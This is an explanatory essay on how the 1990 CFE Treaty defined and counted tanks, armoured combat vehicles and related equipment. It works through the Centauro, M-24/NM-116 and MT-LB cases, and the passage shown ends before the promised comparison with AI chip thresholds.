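# How the CFE Treaty defined and reclassified the weapons it limited, with a comparison to thresholds for AI chips

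## What the treaty limited and why definitions mattered

Twenty-two states, sixteen from NATO and six from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in Paris on 19 November 1990, as the Cold War was ending. The treaty capped five kinds of weapon between the Atlantic Ocean and the Ural Mountains: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. According to the preamble in the official British print, FCDO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), it was meant to balance the two sides' forces at a lower level and remove the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action. The parties began to apply it in July 1992, and it formally entered into force on 9 November of that year.

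The treaty no longer operates between most of its parties. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. The same day, NATO announced that its members intended to suspend the treaty "for as long as necessary". By August 2026, the depositary's register, Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, held suspension notices from every NATO state that is a party and from Belarus, Georgia, Moldova and Kazakhstan. It held none from Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine, but Alexander Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reports that Ukraine had in practice stopped applying the treaty in February 2022. A successor treaty seems unlikely any time soon. The Russian delegation head, Yulia Zhdanova, calls conventional arms talks with the West unworkable until the two sides deal with the causes of the present security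 crisis, according to a Russian state media report of 5 December, Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026).

### The parties and the area

Western governments had tried for about two decades to limit conventional forces in Europe. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks spent some 15 years on limits for manpower and closed in February 1989 without a workable result. The CFE talks opened in Vienna the next month and concentrated on equipment. Negotiators discussed troop numbers but deferred the issue. American negotiators thought that counting equipment would be hard and that counting soldiers might be impossible, according to *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. To count equipment, the parties first had to agree on definitions, such as what qualified as a tank.

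The treaty divides its signatories into two "groups of States Parties" by alliance. One group had signed the Treaty of Warsaw of 1955: Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. The other had signed or joined the Treaty of Brussels of 1948 or the Treaty of Washington of 1949: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Iceland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. East Germany took part in the talks until German unification on 3 October 1990.

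Neither alliance was a party to the treaty. The US State Department explained in its article-by-article analysis, sent to the Senate with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), that the obligations would therefore bind each state even if the alliances changed or disappeared. By then the Warsaw Pact had already ceased to exist as a military alliance. Each group divided its ceilings among its members, and each state was responsible only for its own share. Negotiators had first planned to add a binding limit on both groups together, for example 40,000 tanks. They moved that figure to the preamble, where it is not binding, because one tank over a binding limit would have put all 22 states in violation.

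The treaty's area of application covered all the parties' land territory in Europe, including islands. It ended in the Soviet Union at the Urals, the Ural River and the Caspian Sea, and it excluded south-eastern Turkey. American and Canadian equipment counted only if it was in Europe. This boundary could matter as much as any definition of a weapon. Before signature, the Soviet Union moved a great deal of equipment east of the Urals, where, as FAS notes, no state had to report it, show it to inspectors or reduce it. Some units had no treaty-limited equipment left, and the number of Soviet units and sites that counted as objects of inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

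### The ceilings

The main ceilings applied to each group as a whole. A further limit, the "sufficiency rule", capped any single country at roughly a third of the two groups' combined allowance, and in practice constrained only the Soviet Union.

| Category | Ceiling for each group | Of which in active units | Limit for one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 20,000 |
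| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | no separate limit | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | no separate limit | 1,500 |

Ground equipment above the active-unit figures had to stay in designated storage sites. The treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) site also limits ground equipment by zone, in a series of widening areas around Germany. Each group could keep 7,500 tanks, 11,250 armoured combat vehicles and 5,000 artillery pieces in active units in the innermost zone. The next zone, which reached France, Italy, Britain and the western Soviet Union, allowed 10,300, 19,260 and 9,100 in active units. Within it, the Kiev Military District had a separate cap of 2,250 tanks, 2,500 armoured combat vehicles and 1,500 artillery pieces, including those in storage. The widest zone allowed 15,300, 24,100 and 14,000, also including storage.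 That left each group 4,700 tanks, 5,900 armoured combat vehicles and 6,000 artillery pieces for the flanks, which ran from Norway and the Leningrad district in the north to Turkey and the Transcaucasus in the south. Aircraft and helicopters had no zone limits because they could cross the zones in an hour or two.

The treaty also set sub-limits for armoured combat vehicles, a category that negotiators coined for the treaty and that covers three kinds of vehicle. An armoured personnel carrier transports an infantry squad and as a rule has a weapon of less than 20 mm calibre. An armoured infantry fighting vehicle also transports a squad but has a cannon of at least 20 mm. A heavy armament combat vehicle weighs at least 6 tonnes, has a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm, and is neither a tank nor a troop carrier. Each group of states could have 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, of which no more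 than 18,000 could be infantry fighting vehicles and heavy armament combat vehicles combined, and no more than 1,500 could be heavy armament combat vehicles. A personnel carrier therefore counted against one ceiling and a heavy armament combat vehicle against three, so states had reason to care about which kind of armoured vehicle they owned as well as whether it counted at all.

### What the definitions decided in 1990

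When they signed the treaty, the 22 states declared 201,005 pieces of equipment limited by it, of more than 240 types. FAS lists each group's totals and the resulting reductions.

| Category | NATO group declared | NATO group to reduce | Warsaw Pact group declared | Warsaw Pact group to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 |
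| Artillery pieces | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 |
| Attack helicopters | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |

The Warsaw Pact figures are holdings minus ceilings. For tanks, 33,191 less 20,000 leaves 13,191 to remove. A group above its ceiling had to scrap one more vehicle for each additional one that met a definition. If the tank definition had left out a model of which the eastern group owned a thousand, its members could have kept a thousand more vehicles. The NATO states chose national levels that added up to somewhat less than their group ceilings, so their reductions are larger than the subtraction would give. Their artillery was only 620 pieces above the ceiling, about 3 percent of what they declared, and a slightly narrower definition would have brought them under it. Both groups declared fewer helicopters than the ceiling of 2,000, so a broader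 definition would have forced reductions only after it had used up the remaining room.

The White House told the Senate that states could scrap surplus equipment by cutting it apart, blowing it up, deforming it or smashing it. Within quotas, they could also convert tanks and armoured vehicles to civilian use, fire at them as ground targets, or put equipment on static display. States had to complete a quarter of their reductions within 16 months of entry into force, 60 percent within 28 months and all of them within 40. A state could not reduce its obligation by shipping surplus out of Europe after signature, because the obligation was based on what it had in the area at signature or at entry into force, whichever was more. Graef estimates that more than 70,000 pieces were eventually destroyed, while other estimates are as low as 50,000, depending on the period counted.

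Until the definitions were settled, governments could not say exactly how much they owned. In March 1990 the British defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that it was "not therefore possible to be precise" about holdings, and gave round numbers based on the definitions that western states were then proposing. Hansard (1990) records his figures for NATO as about 2,400 attack helicopters, 6,000 combat aircraft, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 24,000 tanks and 18,000 pieces of artillery. Eight months later the alliance declared about 2,600 more artillery pieces and about 660 fewer attack helicopters. These changes moved NATO above the final treaty's ceiling for artillery and below its ceiling for attack helicopters. Definitions do not explain all of the difference, because Hamilton's figures were approximate and German unification added East German equipment to the western count.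 But unification cannot explain a fall in helicopters, and no treaty yet required anyone to scrap them, so a narrower definition is the more likely cause.

The sharpest dispute was over combat aircraft. The eastern group had over 2,000 more land-based combat aircraft than NATO. NATO wanted a definition by capability, which would count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The eastern states wanted a definition by mission, which would exclude defensive interceptors and combat aircraft in use as trainers, arguing that these did not support ground forces. NATO negotiators feared that this exclusion would create what FAS calls "a legal hiding place". The danger was real because an air force can change an aircraft's mission with an order. The dispute was still so bitter in September 1990 that US Secretary of State James Baker publicly suggested that the treaty might leave out aircraft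 altogether. The final text largely follows NATO's approach. The Soviet side refused to include land-based naval aircraft, so negotiators limited them to 430 per group and 400 per country in a separate political declaration.

### Limited equipment and equipment subject to the treaty

Treaty-limited equipment consists of the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that count against the ceilings. The treaty has a second and wider term, equipment "subject to the Treaty", for everything that states had to include in their exchanges of information. This wider set contains all the limited equipment and adds several kinds of machine that resemble it or share its parts:

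- combat support helicopters, which may have guns and unguided rockets but lack the guided weapons of an attack helicopter, and unarmed transport helicopters;
- primary trainer aircraft, built for basic flying training, and combat-capable trainers that a state has disarmed;
- armoured vehicles that carry and lay bridges, which had a separate limit in active units;
- "look-alikes", vehicles on a troop carrier's chassis that resemble it from outside but cannot carry an infantry squad and have no gun of 20 mm or more.

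States had to report harmless equipment so that inspectors could distinguish it from undeclared weapons. If a state had declared twenty personnel carriers and an inspector found forty tracked vehicles in a shed, the inspector needed to know whether the other twenty were command posts and workshops on the same chassis or undeclared carriers. The American M113 carrier alone had 21 types of look-alike. Armoured ambulances on a carrier's chassis fell outside both sets, in deference to the Geneva Convention of 1949, and states did not have to report them.

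### From a single machine to a count

An official checking whether a machine in the area of application counted would start with the definitions. Most combine a description of the weapon's military role with some measurable feature. A battle tank, for instance, is the main weapon of armoured formations, and a tracked one weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and has a gun of at least 75 mm that can rotate 360 degrees.

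Negotiators then used the definitions to decide which models to list in the Protocol on Existing Types, which names the models that belonged to each category in November 1990. Listing a model normally settled its classification, because all versions of a listed type generally counted in the same category. An unlisted model could still meet a definition. France's VBC-90, for example, met the definition of a heavy armament combat vehicle and France had to report it, but it was not listed because only French paramilitary forces had it.

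Article III exempted seven classes of equipment from the count, even if the equipment met a treaty definition. The exemptions covered equipment that was being manufactured, used solely for research and development, part of a historical collection, awaiting disposal after decommissioning, awaiting export, or crossing the area for no more than seven days, along with some armoured vehicles and helicopters of internal security forces. FAS's *Article III*, the State Department's commentary on these rules, describes a two-part test in which equipment had to belong to one of these classes and the numbers had to fit the state's normal practice before the treaty, so a government that suddenly reported several hundred tanks in museums would have had to account for them.

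Finally, a state could modify some equipment so that it no longer counted. It could remove the relevant weapon equipment from certain combat-capable trainer aircraft and from multi-purpose attack helicopters, certify the result under inspection and take the aircraft off its count. There was also a procedure for modifying one type of armoured personnel carrier, but none for tanks or artillery.

Disagreements over any of these answers went to the Joint Consultative Group, where every party had a seat and which met in regular session twice a year. The group dealt with compliance questions, kept the lists up to date and could make minor technical changes without a formal amendment. It decided by consensus, so any party could block a decision. A state that suspected another of leaving a new weapon out of its reports could demand an explanation there. If the other government refused to give way,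 the complaining state had only the remedies that the treaty and general international law allowed. Russia kept its seat for more than seven years after it suspended the treaty, and left the group in March 2015.

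## Battle tanks and other gun vehicles: the Italian Centauro

The treaty, in the copy held by FAS, first defines a battle tank in general terms as a self-propelled armoured fighting vehicle with heavy firepower, mainly from a high-velocity gun that fires directly at armoured and other targets. It has high cross-country mobility and a high level of self-protection, and its main job is not to carry troops. Such vehicles are the principal weapon of tank and other armoured formations.

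Under the treaty's physical criteria, a battle tank has tracks, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and carries a gun of at least 75 mm that can rotate through 360 degrees. The definition also covers "any wheeled armoured fighting vehicles entering into service" that meet all the other criteria.

The measurements leave out much of what makes a tank dangerous. Koulik and Kokoski (1991), two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divide a tank's offensive power into mobility, firepower and armour in *Verification of the CFE Treaty*. The definition uses calibre to measure firepower and weight as a rough substitute for armour, but it has no measure of mobility. A ratio of weight to volume would have measured armour better but complicated the definition. A stabilised gun also makes a tank more useful in an attack, because it lets the tank fire on the move. An inspector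 can check calibre from outside with a tape measure, but would have to get inside the vehicle to check for a stabilised gun. Laser range-finders would have been harder still to control, because a crew could fit them quickly.

Weight is harder to check by eye, so inspectors depended more on what governments told them. Each state had to give the others the unladen weight and main gun calibre of every model of tank and heavy armament combat vehicle.

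### Unladen weight

Unladen weight excludes ammunition, fuel, oil and lubricants, spare parts, tools and accessories, removable snorkelling equipment, and the crew and their kit. It also excludes removable reactive armour, the explosive-filled blocks that crews fix to the outside of a vehicle to disrupt incoming warheads. Only the definitions of the battle tank and the heavy armament combat vehicle use unladen weight.

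The State Department gave no reason for leaving out reactive armour, but if the blocks counted, a state could take a vehicle near the threshold out of the tank category by removing them before an inspection. Koulik and Kokoski similarly thought that limits on extra armour would have been useless, because a state could add it after each inspection. They cite a report that reactive armour could add 1.5 to 2 tonnes to some French equipment, about a tenth of the 16.5-tonne threshold.

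Because the treaty excludes reactive armour from a vehicle's weight, a government cannot take a tank off its count by removing the armour blocks, and adding them does not turn a lighter vehicle into a tank. A state could therefore give its lighter gun vehicles noticeably better protection without using up any of its tank allowance. The text mentions only reactive armour, however, so on a plain reading, ordinary steel plates bolted to the hull would still count towards the weight.

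### Purpose before parameters

A vehicle could fit the general description but miss one of the measurements. In the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, the State Department argued that the description then takes precedence, because the drafters had indented the measurements beneath it.

The treaty's measurements described the tanks of 1990, and new technology could let an engineer design around them. The State Department gave the example of a vehicle built to do a tank's job with a gun that was smaller than 75 mm but more capable, and said it "might very well be deemed a battle tank". The parties could take such a case to the Joint Consultative Group or to a conference and, if they all agreed, change the measurements to include the vehicle.

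Suppose a state equips its tank divisions with a 40-tonne tracked vehicle whose 60 mm gun can penetrate other tanks. The gun is too small for the vehicle to qualify as a battle tank or a heavy armament combat vehicle, both of which require at least 75 mm. The vehicle also carries no infantry squad, so it is not a troop carrier. If the measurements were decisive, such a powerful vehicle would count against no limit. If the general description of a battle tank takes precedence, other governments have grounds to object. They could also cite the definition of an armoured combat vehicle, which requires only armour, self-propulsion and cross-country capability. The State Department thought that this general wording, too, took precedence over the three kinds of vehicle listed beneath it.

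Sweden's Strv 103 would have failed the 360-degree test, although Swedish armoured units used it as a main battle tank. It had no turret, and its crew aimed the fixed 105 mm gun by turning and tilting the whole vehicle. Sweden was not a party to the treaty, so the tank never had to be classified under it.

It is less clear how much force the rule of precedence had. The state that owned the 60 mm tank could have refused to agree. The State Department was explaining the treaty to American senators, and its reading did not bind the other 21 signatories. The treaty's text does not establish which part prevails. An argument from indentation is also weak, because the description and the measurements run together in a single paragraph in FAS's online copy.

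The measurements were enough to classify most vehicles that already existed. According to the State Department, negotiators developed them to decide which current vehicles to list as tanks, and every tank on the 1990 list met them. But the description was probably needed for at least one existing vehicle, the Soviet BMP-3. It has tracks, a turret and a 100 mm gun, and it weighs nearly 19 tonnes loaded, so by the measurements alone it is a tank or close to one. It also carries an infantry squad, and its gun has a low muzzle velocity. Negotiators listed it as an infantry fighting vehicle.

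### How 13 tonnes became 16.5

NATO and the Warsaw Pact began with very different drafts, which Houser (1990) compared during the talks in *Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, a report for the US Department of Energy. The Warsaw Pact's draft of January 1990 defined a battle tank without numbers, as an armoured combat vehicle with high firepower and cross-country mobility that engages armoured and other targets mainly with its main gun.

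NATO's draft, dated a month later, already had a set of measurements and most of the final description. It defined tanks then in service as tracked vehicles of at least 13 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 mm in a rotating turret. Future tracked vehicles would count as tanks from the same weight, but future wheeled ones only from 20 tonnes.

The eastern states wanted a tank threshold of 13 tonnes for both tracked and wheeled vehicles. NATO had accepted that figure for tracked vehicles but insisted on 20 tonnes for wheeled ones. According to Houser, France and Italy wanted to build heavy wheeled gun vehicles, and with a lower threshold they would have had to destroy a main battle tank for each one. Under NATO's scheme, vehicles with a large gun that weighed more than 7 tonnes but less than the tank thresholds would go into a separate class, the heavy armament combat vehicle. The eastern states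 objected that this would let NATO build such vehicles in large numbers. NATO, which had about 2,000 of them, offered a cap of 3,000 for each side.

The final treaty sets the same minimum weight for tracked and wheeled vehicles, as the eastern states had wanted, but the figure is 16.5 tonnes, halfway between 13 and 20. The negotiators may have split the difference, though Houser wrote before the figure was settled and the State Department did not explain it.

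The compromise also affected tracked vehicles, on which the two sides had already agreed. The Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank, weighs about 14 tonnes loaded, and the French AMX-13 about 15. Both would have been near a 13-tonne threshold but are safely under one of 16.5, so the higher figure kept light tanks on both sides out of the tank count.

The 75 mm minimum seems to have been less contentious. It was in NATO's drafts for both kinds of vehicle and did not change. It was low enough to include the 76 mm guns of several light tanks. The final text is broader than NATO's draft in another respect, because it requires only a gun that can turn through 360 degrees, where the draft required a turret. A future tank with an externally mounted gun and no turret would still qualify.

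### Heavy armament combat vehicles

A heavy armament combat vehicle must weigh at least 6 tonnes unladen and have a gun of at least 75 mm calibre. The definition has no requirements for tracks, turrets or how far the gun can turn. The class covers vehicles that have a tank-sized gun but fall outside the tank definition for some other reason.

The models in the class have little else in common. FAS's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) lists eleven western models, most of them armoured cars and light tanks, and four eastern ones: the PT-76 and three Soviet assault guns from the Second World War. This difference helps explain why the eastern states saw the class as a western privilege.

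The table compares some of these models with similar vehicles on either side of the line. Weights are approximate and include combat load, as is usual in military handbooks. Unladen weights are lower, commonly by a tonne or more, but the difference could affect the classification of only two models in the table, the M-24 and the NM-116.

| Vehicle | Loaded weight | Main gun | Gun traverse | Tracks or wheels | Classification in 1990 |
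|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-41 | 23.5 t | 76 mm | 360° | Tracks | Battle tank |
| NM-116 | 18 t | 90 mm | 360° | Tracks | Battle tank |
| M-24 | 18 t | 75 mm | 360° | Tracks | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| AMX-13 | 15 t | 75, 90 or 105 mm | 360° | Tracks | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| PT-76 | 14 t | 76 mm | 360° | Tracks | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| Scorpion | 8 t | 76 mm | 360° | Tracks | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
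| AMX-10RC | 16 t | 105 mm | 360° | Wheels | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| JPK-90 | 27 t | 90 mm | Limited | Tracks | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| SU-100 | 32 t | 100 mm | Limited | Tracks | Heavy armament combat vehicle |
| AML-90 | 5.5 t | 90 mm | 360° | Wheels | Not listed |
| Centauro | 24 t | 105 mm | 360° | Wheels | Not listed; to count as a battle tank once in service |

The AMX-13, the PT-76, the British Scorpion and the French AMX-10RC are too light to be tanks. The AMX-10RC also has wheels, but the sentence about wheeled vehicles "entering into service" did not apply to it because it was already in service in 1990. The AML-90, a small French armoured car with a gun as large as the JPK-90's, weighs less than even the 6-tonne minimum.

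The JPK-90, a German-designed tank destroyer, and the Soviet SU-100 are in the lesser class, although both weigh much more than the tank threshold. Their guns sit in the front of the hull and swing only a little to each side, so the crew has to turn the whole vehicle to aim any further. Soviet engineers built the SU-100 on the chassis of the T-34, which is on the tank list, and gave it a bigger gun than the T-34 had. The lesser class also includes the ISU-152, which has a 152 mm gun and weighs about 46 tonnes.

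This outcome is defensible for old assault guns, which few armies would have chosen to lead an attack in 1990. The bigger worry was new designs. Koulik and Kokoski warned that future heavy armament combat vehicles could "dramatically augment the offensive capability of armoured units". Thin armour made them unsuitable for a long offensive, but they were fast enough to play a key part in a rapid one alongside tanks. The treaty's sub-limit of 1,500 for each group addressed that risk. It was half of what NATO had offered and about 500 below what Houser thought NATO already had, although the definition had changed in the meantime.

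### The M-24 and the NM-116

The M-24 Chaffee was an American light tank of the Second World War. In the 1970s Norway rebuilt some of its M-24s with a French 90 mm gun and a new diesel engine and renamed them the NM-116. Although the two vehicles are nearly the same, negotiators in 1990 listed the NM-116 as a tank and the M-24 as a heavy armament combat vehicle.

The NM-116 and the M-24 both have tracks, a turret and a large enough gun. Since every listed tank met the measurements, the NM-116 must have weighed at least 16.5 tonnes unladen. The M-24 must have failed either the weight test or the general description, which requires a "high level of self-protection". Negotiators listed its American successor, the M-41, as a battle tank, although that was also a thinly armoured light tank. This weakens the argument that the M-24, a light tank from the 1940s, had too little protection to fit the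 description.

Weight is the more likely explanation. An M-24 weighs a little over 18 tonnes loaded and about 16.5 tonnes without its crew, fuel, ammunition and tools. A few hundred kilograms could have put the two models on opposite sides of the threshold. Each government supplied the weights of its own equipment and was responsible for their accuracy, so the difference might even have come from how two governments calculated unladen weight.

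Norway's rebuilt tank, the NM-116, needed its own entry on the list. Otherwise it could have counted as a version of the M-24, and therefore as a heavy armament combat vehicle, despite its larger gun.

### The Centauro

Italy was developing the vehicle that caused the argument over wheels. The Italian army wanted a wheeled tank destroyer with high mobility and the firepower of the German Leopard 1 tank it already used, according to Army Recognition's *Italy may have started delivering B1 Centauro tank destroyers to Ukraine*. The result, the B1 Centauro, has eight wheels and a stabilised 105 mm gun in a turret. Production ran from 1991 to 2006 and totalled more than 490 vehicles.

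The State Department told the Senate that negotiators had added the sentence on wheeled vehicles because of an agreement that one model, the Centauro, would count as a battle tank when it entered service with Italy's armed forces. The treaty itself does not name the Centauro, and neither does the 1990 list, which covered only existing types.

Without that agreement, Italy could reasonably have argued that the Centauro was not a battle tank. It met every technical criterion except tracks, but it fit the general description less well. Its armour was thin by the standards of a main battle tank, and it was not meant to be the principal weapon of tank formations. FAS's *B1 Centauro tank destroyer* gives its main mission as protecting lighter vehicles and cavalry units, and describes it as a "tank destroyer/wheeled tank". If a vehicle's purpose takes precedence over its measurements, a government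 can use that rule to exclude a vehicle from the tank category as well as to include one. The understanding about the Centauro settled its classification before Italy had hundreds of them.

NATO's earlier proposal might not have helped Italy anyway. The finished Centauro weighs around 24 tonnes loaded, well above the 20 tonnes that NATO had wanted for wheeled vehicles. Either the negotiators expected a lighter vehicle or the figure suited France better than Italy. Classifying the Centauro as a heavy armament combat vehicle would also have caused a problem, because several hundred of them would have used up much of the 1,500-vehicle limit that all 16 NATO states shared. As a tank, each Centauro counted against Italy's much larger tank allowance, and Italy could scrap old tanks to make room.

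It is uncertain whether Italy went on to declare the Centauro as a tank. Governments exchanged figures for each model, but the British Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2014) gives only national totals. Italy declared 1,199 battle tanks at the start of 2009 and 1,173 at the start of 2014, against a ceiling of 1,348. Its modern tank, the Ariete, accounts for only 200 of these. Even if the 2014 figure included every Centauro ever built, more than 480 vehicles would remain, so Italy must have been declaring many older tanks.

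Those older tanks could also account for the whole remainder, since a declared total can include vehicles that no army would take to war. Of the 392 battle tanks that Britain declared in 2007, 43 were Chieftains and Centurions kept as training aids, museum pieces and displays at barracks entrances. The Italian totals are therefore consistent with the 1990 understanding but do not confirm it. If Italy did leave the Centauro out of its declared total, it also had little reason to do so by then, unless it had more than about 150 of them in the area.

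The same question applies to the Centauro's successor, which has a larger gun. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Nuova Blindo Centauro (EI)* (2024) describes the new model as mainly a vehicle for tactical reconnaissance, yet compares its 120 mm gun with that of a modern main battle tank. Italy has ordered 150, according to Janes. Foss (2023), in *Italy reveals future armoured vehicle upgrade plans*, reported that the vehicle was already entering service in January 2023, ten months before NATO announced the suspension of the treaty. It weighs about 30 tonnes and has a rotating turret, so it met every measurement for a wheeled battle tank, whatever role the army gave it.

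## Troop carriers and their look-alikes: the Soviet MT-LB

Troop carriers were harder to count than tanks because armies used the same hulls for command posts, radio stations, mortars, workshops and ambulances. Troop carriers also made up most of the largest category, armoured combat vehicles, of which the 22 states declared about 77,400 in 1990. A rule about which hulls counted could therefore change a country's total by thousands.

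### Personnel carriers and fighting vehicles

A cannon of at least 20 mm separates an armoured infantry fighting vehicle from an armoured personnel carrier, but the treaty's definitions also differ in other ways. A personnel carrier is "designed and equipped to transport a combat infantry squad", and its weapon is smaller than 20 mm "as a rule". A fighting vehicle is designed and equipped *primarily* to transport a squad. It normally lets the troops fire from inside, behind its armour, and it sometimes has an anti-tank missile launcher as well as its cannon. It serves as the principal weapon of mechanised infantry, and it came under a tighter sub-limit.

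The cannon requirement is the only firm test for a fighting vehicle. A vehicle with a 25 mm cannon and no firing ports can still be a fighting vehicle, because its troops need only "normally" be able to shoot from inside. Firing ports also don't turn a personnel carrier into a fighting vehicle. The Soviet MT-LB has four, according to FAS's *MT-LB Multipurpose Armoured Vehicle*, but its standard weapon is a machine gun and negotiators listed it as a personnel carrier.

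The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in *The CFE Treaty* (1991), left out the word "normally" in summarising the definitions for other senators and described the troops' ability to fire from inside as a fixed feature of fighting vehicles. If that had been the rule, a government could have moved a fighting vehicle into the less restricted class by welding its firing ports shut.

The 1990 list separates personnel carriers from fighting vehicles by their guns. The copy held by FAS lists the Dutch YPR-765 and the basic British AFV 432 as personnel carriers, but it lists the YPR-765 with a 25 mm cannon and the AFV 432 with a 30 mm Rarden cannon as fighting vehicles.

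The phrase "as a rule" leaves more room for argument, but it was useful for carriers with unusual weapons. An automatic grenade launcher, for example, typically has a calibre of 30 or 40 mm but is not a cannon, so a strict 20 mm limit would have left a troop carrier with such a launcher in neither class. A government could also have used the phrase to claim that a vehicle with a 25 mm cannon was a personnel carrier that was an exception to the rule. But it would have had to argue that carrying infantry was not the vehicle's primary purpose, since otherwise the vehicle would fit the definition of a fighting vehicle.

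The treaty also leaves the size of a "combat infantry squad" open, and the phrase is not among the 25 terms that Article II defines. Negotiators did not insist on a full squad when they drew up the list of fighting vehicles. They included the American M3 Bradley along with the M2, although the M3 is a scout version with room for only two soldiers besides its crew. They also included the Soviet BRM-1, a reconnaissance version of the BMP-1.

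### Why look-alikes needed their own category

Without the look-alike category, many command posts and radio vehicles might have counted against the ceilings, because a radio station in an armoured hull meets the treaty's general definition of an armoured combat vehicle. A state at its ceiling might then have had to scrap a troop carrier for every command post it kept. In the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, the State Department described look-alikes as special exceptions that met the general definition but did not count. To qualify, a vehicle on a troop carrier's chassis had to be unable to carry a squad, whether its manufacturer had built it that way or its owner had altered it, and it could not have a gun of 20 mm or more.

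Look-alikes had many jobs. Of the 21 versions of the American M113 that FAS counts, seven carry mortars and at least four are command posts, judging by their designations. Others direct artillery fire, control aircraft or handle signals. The eastern half of the list is mostly command, radio and repair vehicles, plus a version of the OT-64 carrier listed only as "PROPAGANDA".

Some look-alikes were powerful weapons. The look-alike definition excludes vehicles with large cannons and guns, but not those with missile launchers or mortars. An M113 with TOW missiles, which can destroy a tank from more than three kilometres away, did not count against any ceiling, while an ordinary M113 with a machine gun and an infantry squad did. Carriers with 81 mm mortars were also exempt from the limits because the treaty's artillery category starts at 100 mm. The 107 mm mortar on the M106, a vehicle derived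 from the M113, counted as artillery even though the vehicle itself was a look-alike.

This gap may be defensible because the treaty aimed to prevent surprise attack and large-scale offensives. Such operations need infantry who can keep up with tanks, while anti-tank missiles are at least as useful to a defender as to an attacker. But the exemption applied however an army planned to use the missiles.

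Armies sometimes made the resemblance as close as they could, because a command or observation vehicle that stands out attracts fire. The artillery observation version of Britain's Warrior fighting vehicle has a dummy gun in place of its 30 mm cannon, and an inspector could easily have mistaken it for an ordinary Warrior at a distance. States therefore had to provide interior photographs of each type of look-alike, showing the feature that set it apart, as well as the exterior photographs required for all listed equipment.

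### The BTR-40 and the modified type rule

Negotiators named the exempt versions in the Protocol on Existing Types, rather than leaving inspectors to apply the look-alike definition to each vehicle they found. They also changed the type rule to match. Every version of a listed personnel carrier counts as a personnel carrier unless it is on the look-alike list, and the same rule applies to fighting vehicles. Heavy armament combat vehicles have no look-alike list, so all versions of a listed type count.

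The State Department used the BTR-40, a small Soviet wheeled carrier from about 1950, to explain the rule. The list of look-alikes includes only one version of the BTR-40, the BTR-40 CP, so that version did not count. All other BTR-40s counted, even if they appeared to be look-alikes or could not serve as troop carriers.

The BTR-40A, for instance, had a pair of 14.5 mm anti-aircraft machine guns where the squad would normally sit. It seems to have met the definition of a look-alike, because it could not carry a squad and its guns were smaller than 20 mm. But it was not on the list, so any that an army still had in the treaty area would have counted as personnel carriers.

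The modified type rule made the count much harder to manipulate, though it can seem unfair to a state that had a few odd conversions. If function alone had determined which vehicles counted, a local commander could have reduced the total by unbolting some seats before an inspection. Under the rule, removing seats would not have changed the count. A government that wanted to exempt a new version had to report it and get the other parties to agree to change the list.

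Other governments could challenge a vehicle's status as a look-alike if it no longer fitted the definition, for example because an army had refitted a command vehicle to carry a squad. In *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011), the U.S. Department of State accused Russia of a related violation. It said that Russia had improperly reported some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later stopped reporting them at all. It also said that Russia had failed to declare some look-alikes.

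The modified rule was less convenient when a state gave a carrier a bigger gun. Army Recognition describes versions of the MT-LB with 23 mm and 30 mm guns. Those that still carry a squad fit the definition of a fighting vehicle. But the basic MT-LB is on the list of personnel carriers, and all its versions count as personnel carriers unless they are look-alikes. Taken literally, the rule would keep the upgraded vehicle out of the tighter sub-limit. The parties could fix this by listing the new version separately, as they had done in 1990 with the cannon-armed AFV 432, but they needed consensus.

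### Ambulances

The treaty counts armoured ambulances based on personnel carriers as neither armoured combat vehicles nor look-alikes, because the Geneva Convention of 12 August 1949 on wounded and sick soldiers gives ambulances a special status. Governments therefore did not have to list each model, photograph its interior or report how many they had. The provision refers only to personnel carriers, so an ambulance on the chassis of a fighting vehicle would presumably have had to be on the look-alike list.

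An ambulance was therefore easier to exempt than a command post, and the treaty set no limit on how many ambulances a state could have. A dishonest government could have painted a red cross on an ordinary carrier and left it out of its reports. Stretchers would have made the disguise more convincing, and soldiers could have removed them quickly.

Russia left more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its July 1997 data by marking them as ambulances, according to the Arms Control Association's account of an annual American compliance report. The number was small for a country with thousands of armoured vehicles, but the U.S. Department of State still listed the "improper designation" of armoured vehicles as ambulances among its unresolved Russian compliance issues in 2011.

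### The argument over the MT-LB

The MT-LB caused a much larger problem. It is a low, tracked, amphibious vehicle that a Kharkiv tractor factory began building in the 1960s to succeed an earlier armoured artillery tractor. The standard version has a one-man turret with a 7.62 mm machine gun. Ten infantrymen can sit behind the crew on folding canvas seats, facing inwards, and leave through two rear doors. The vehicle can carry a squad, or it can tow a gun and carry the gun's crew and ammunition.

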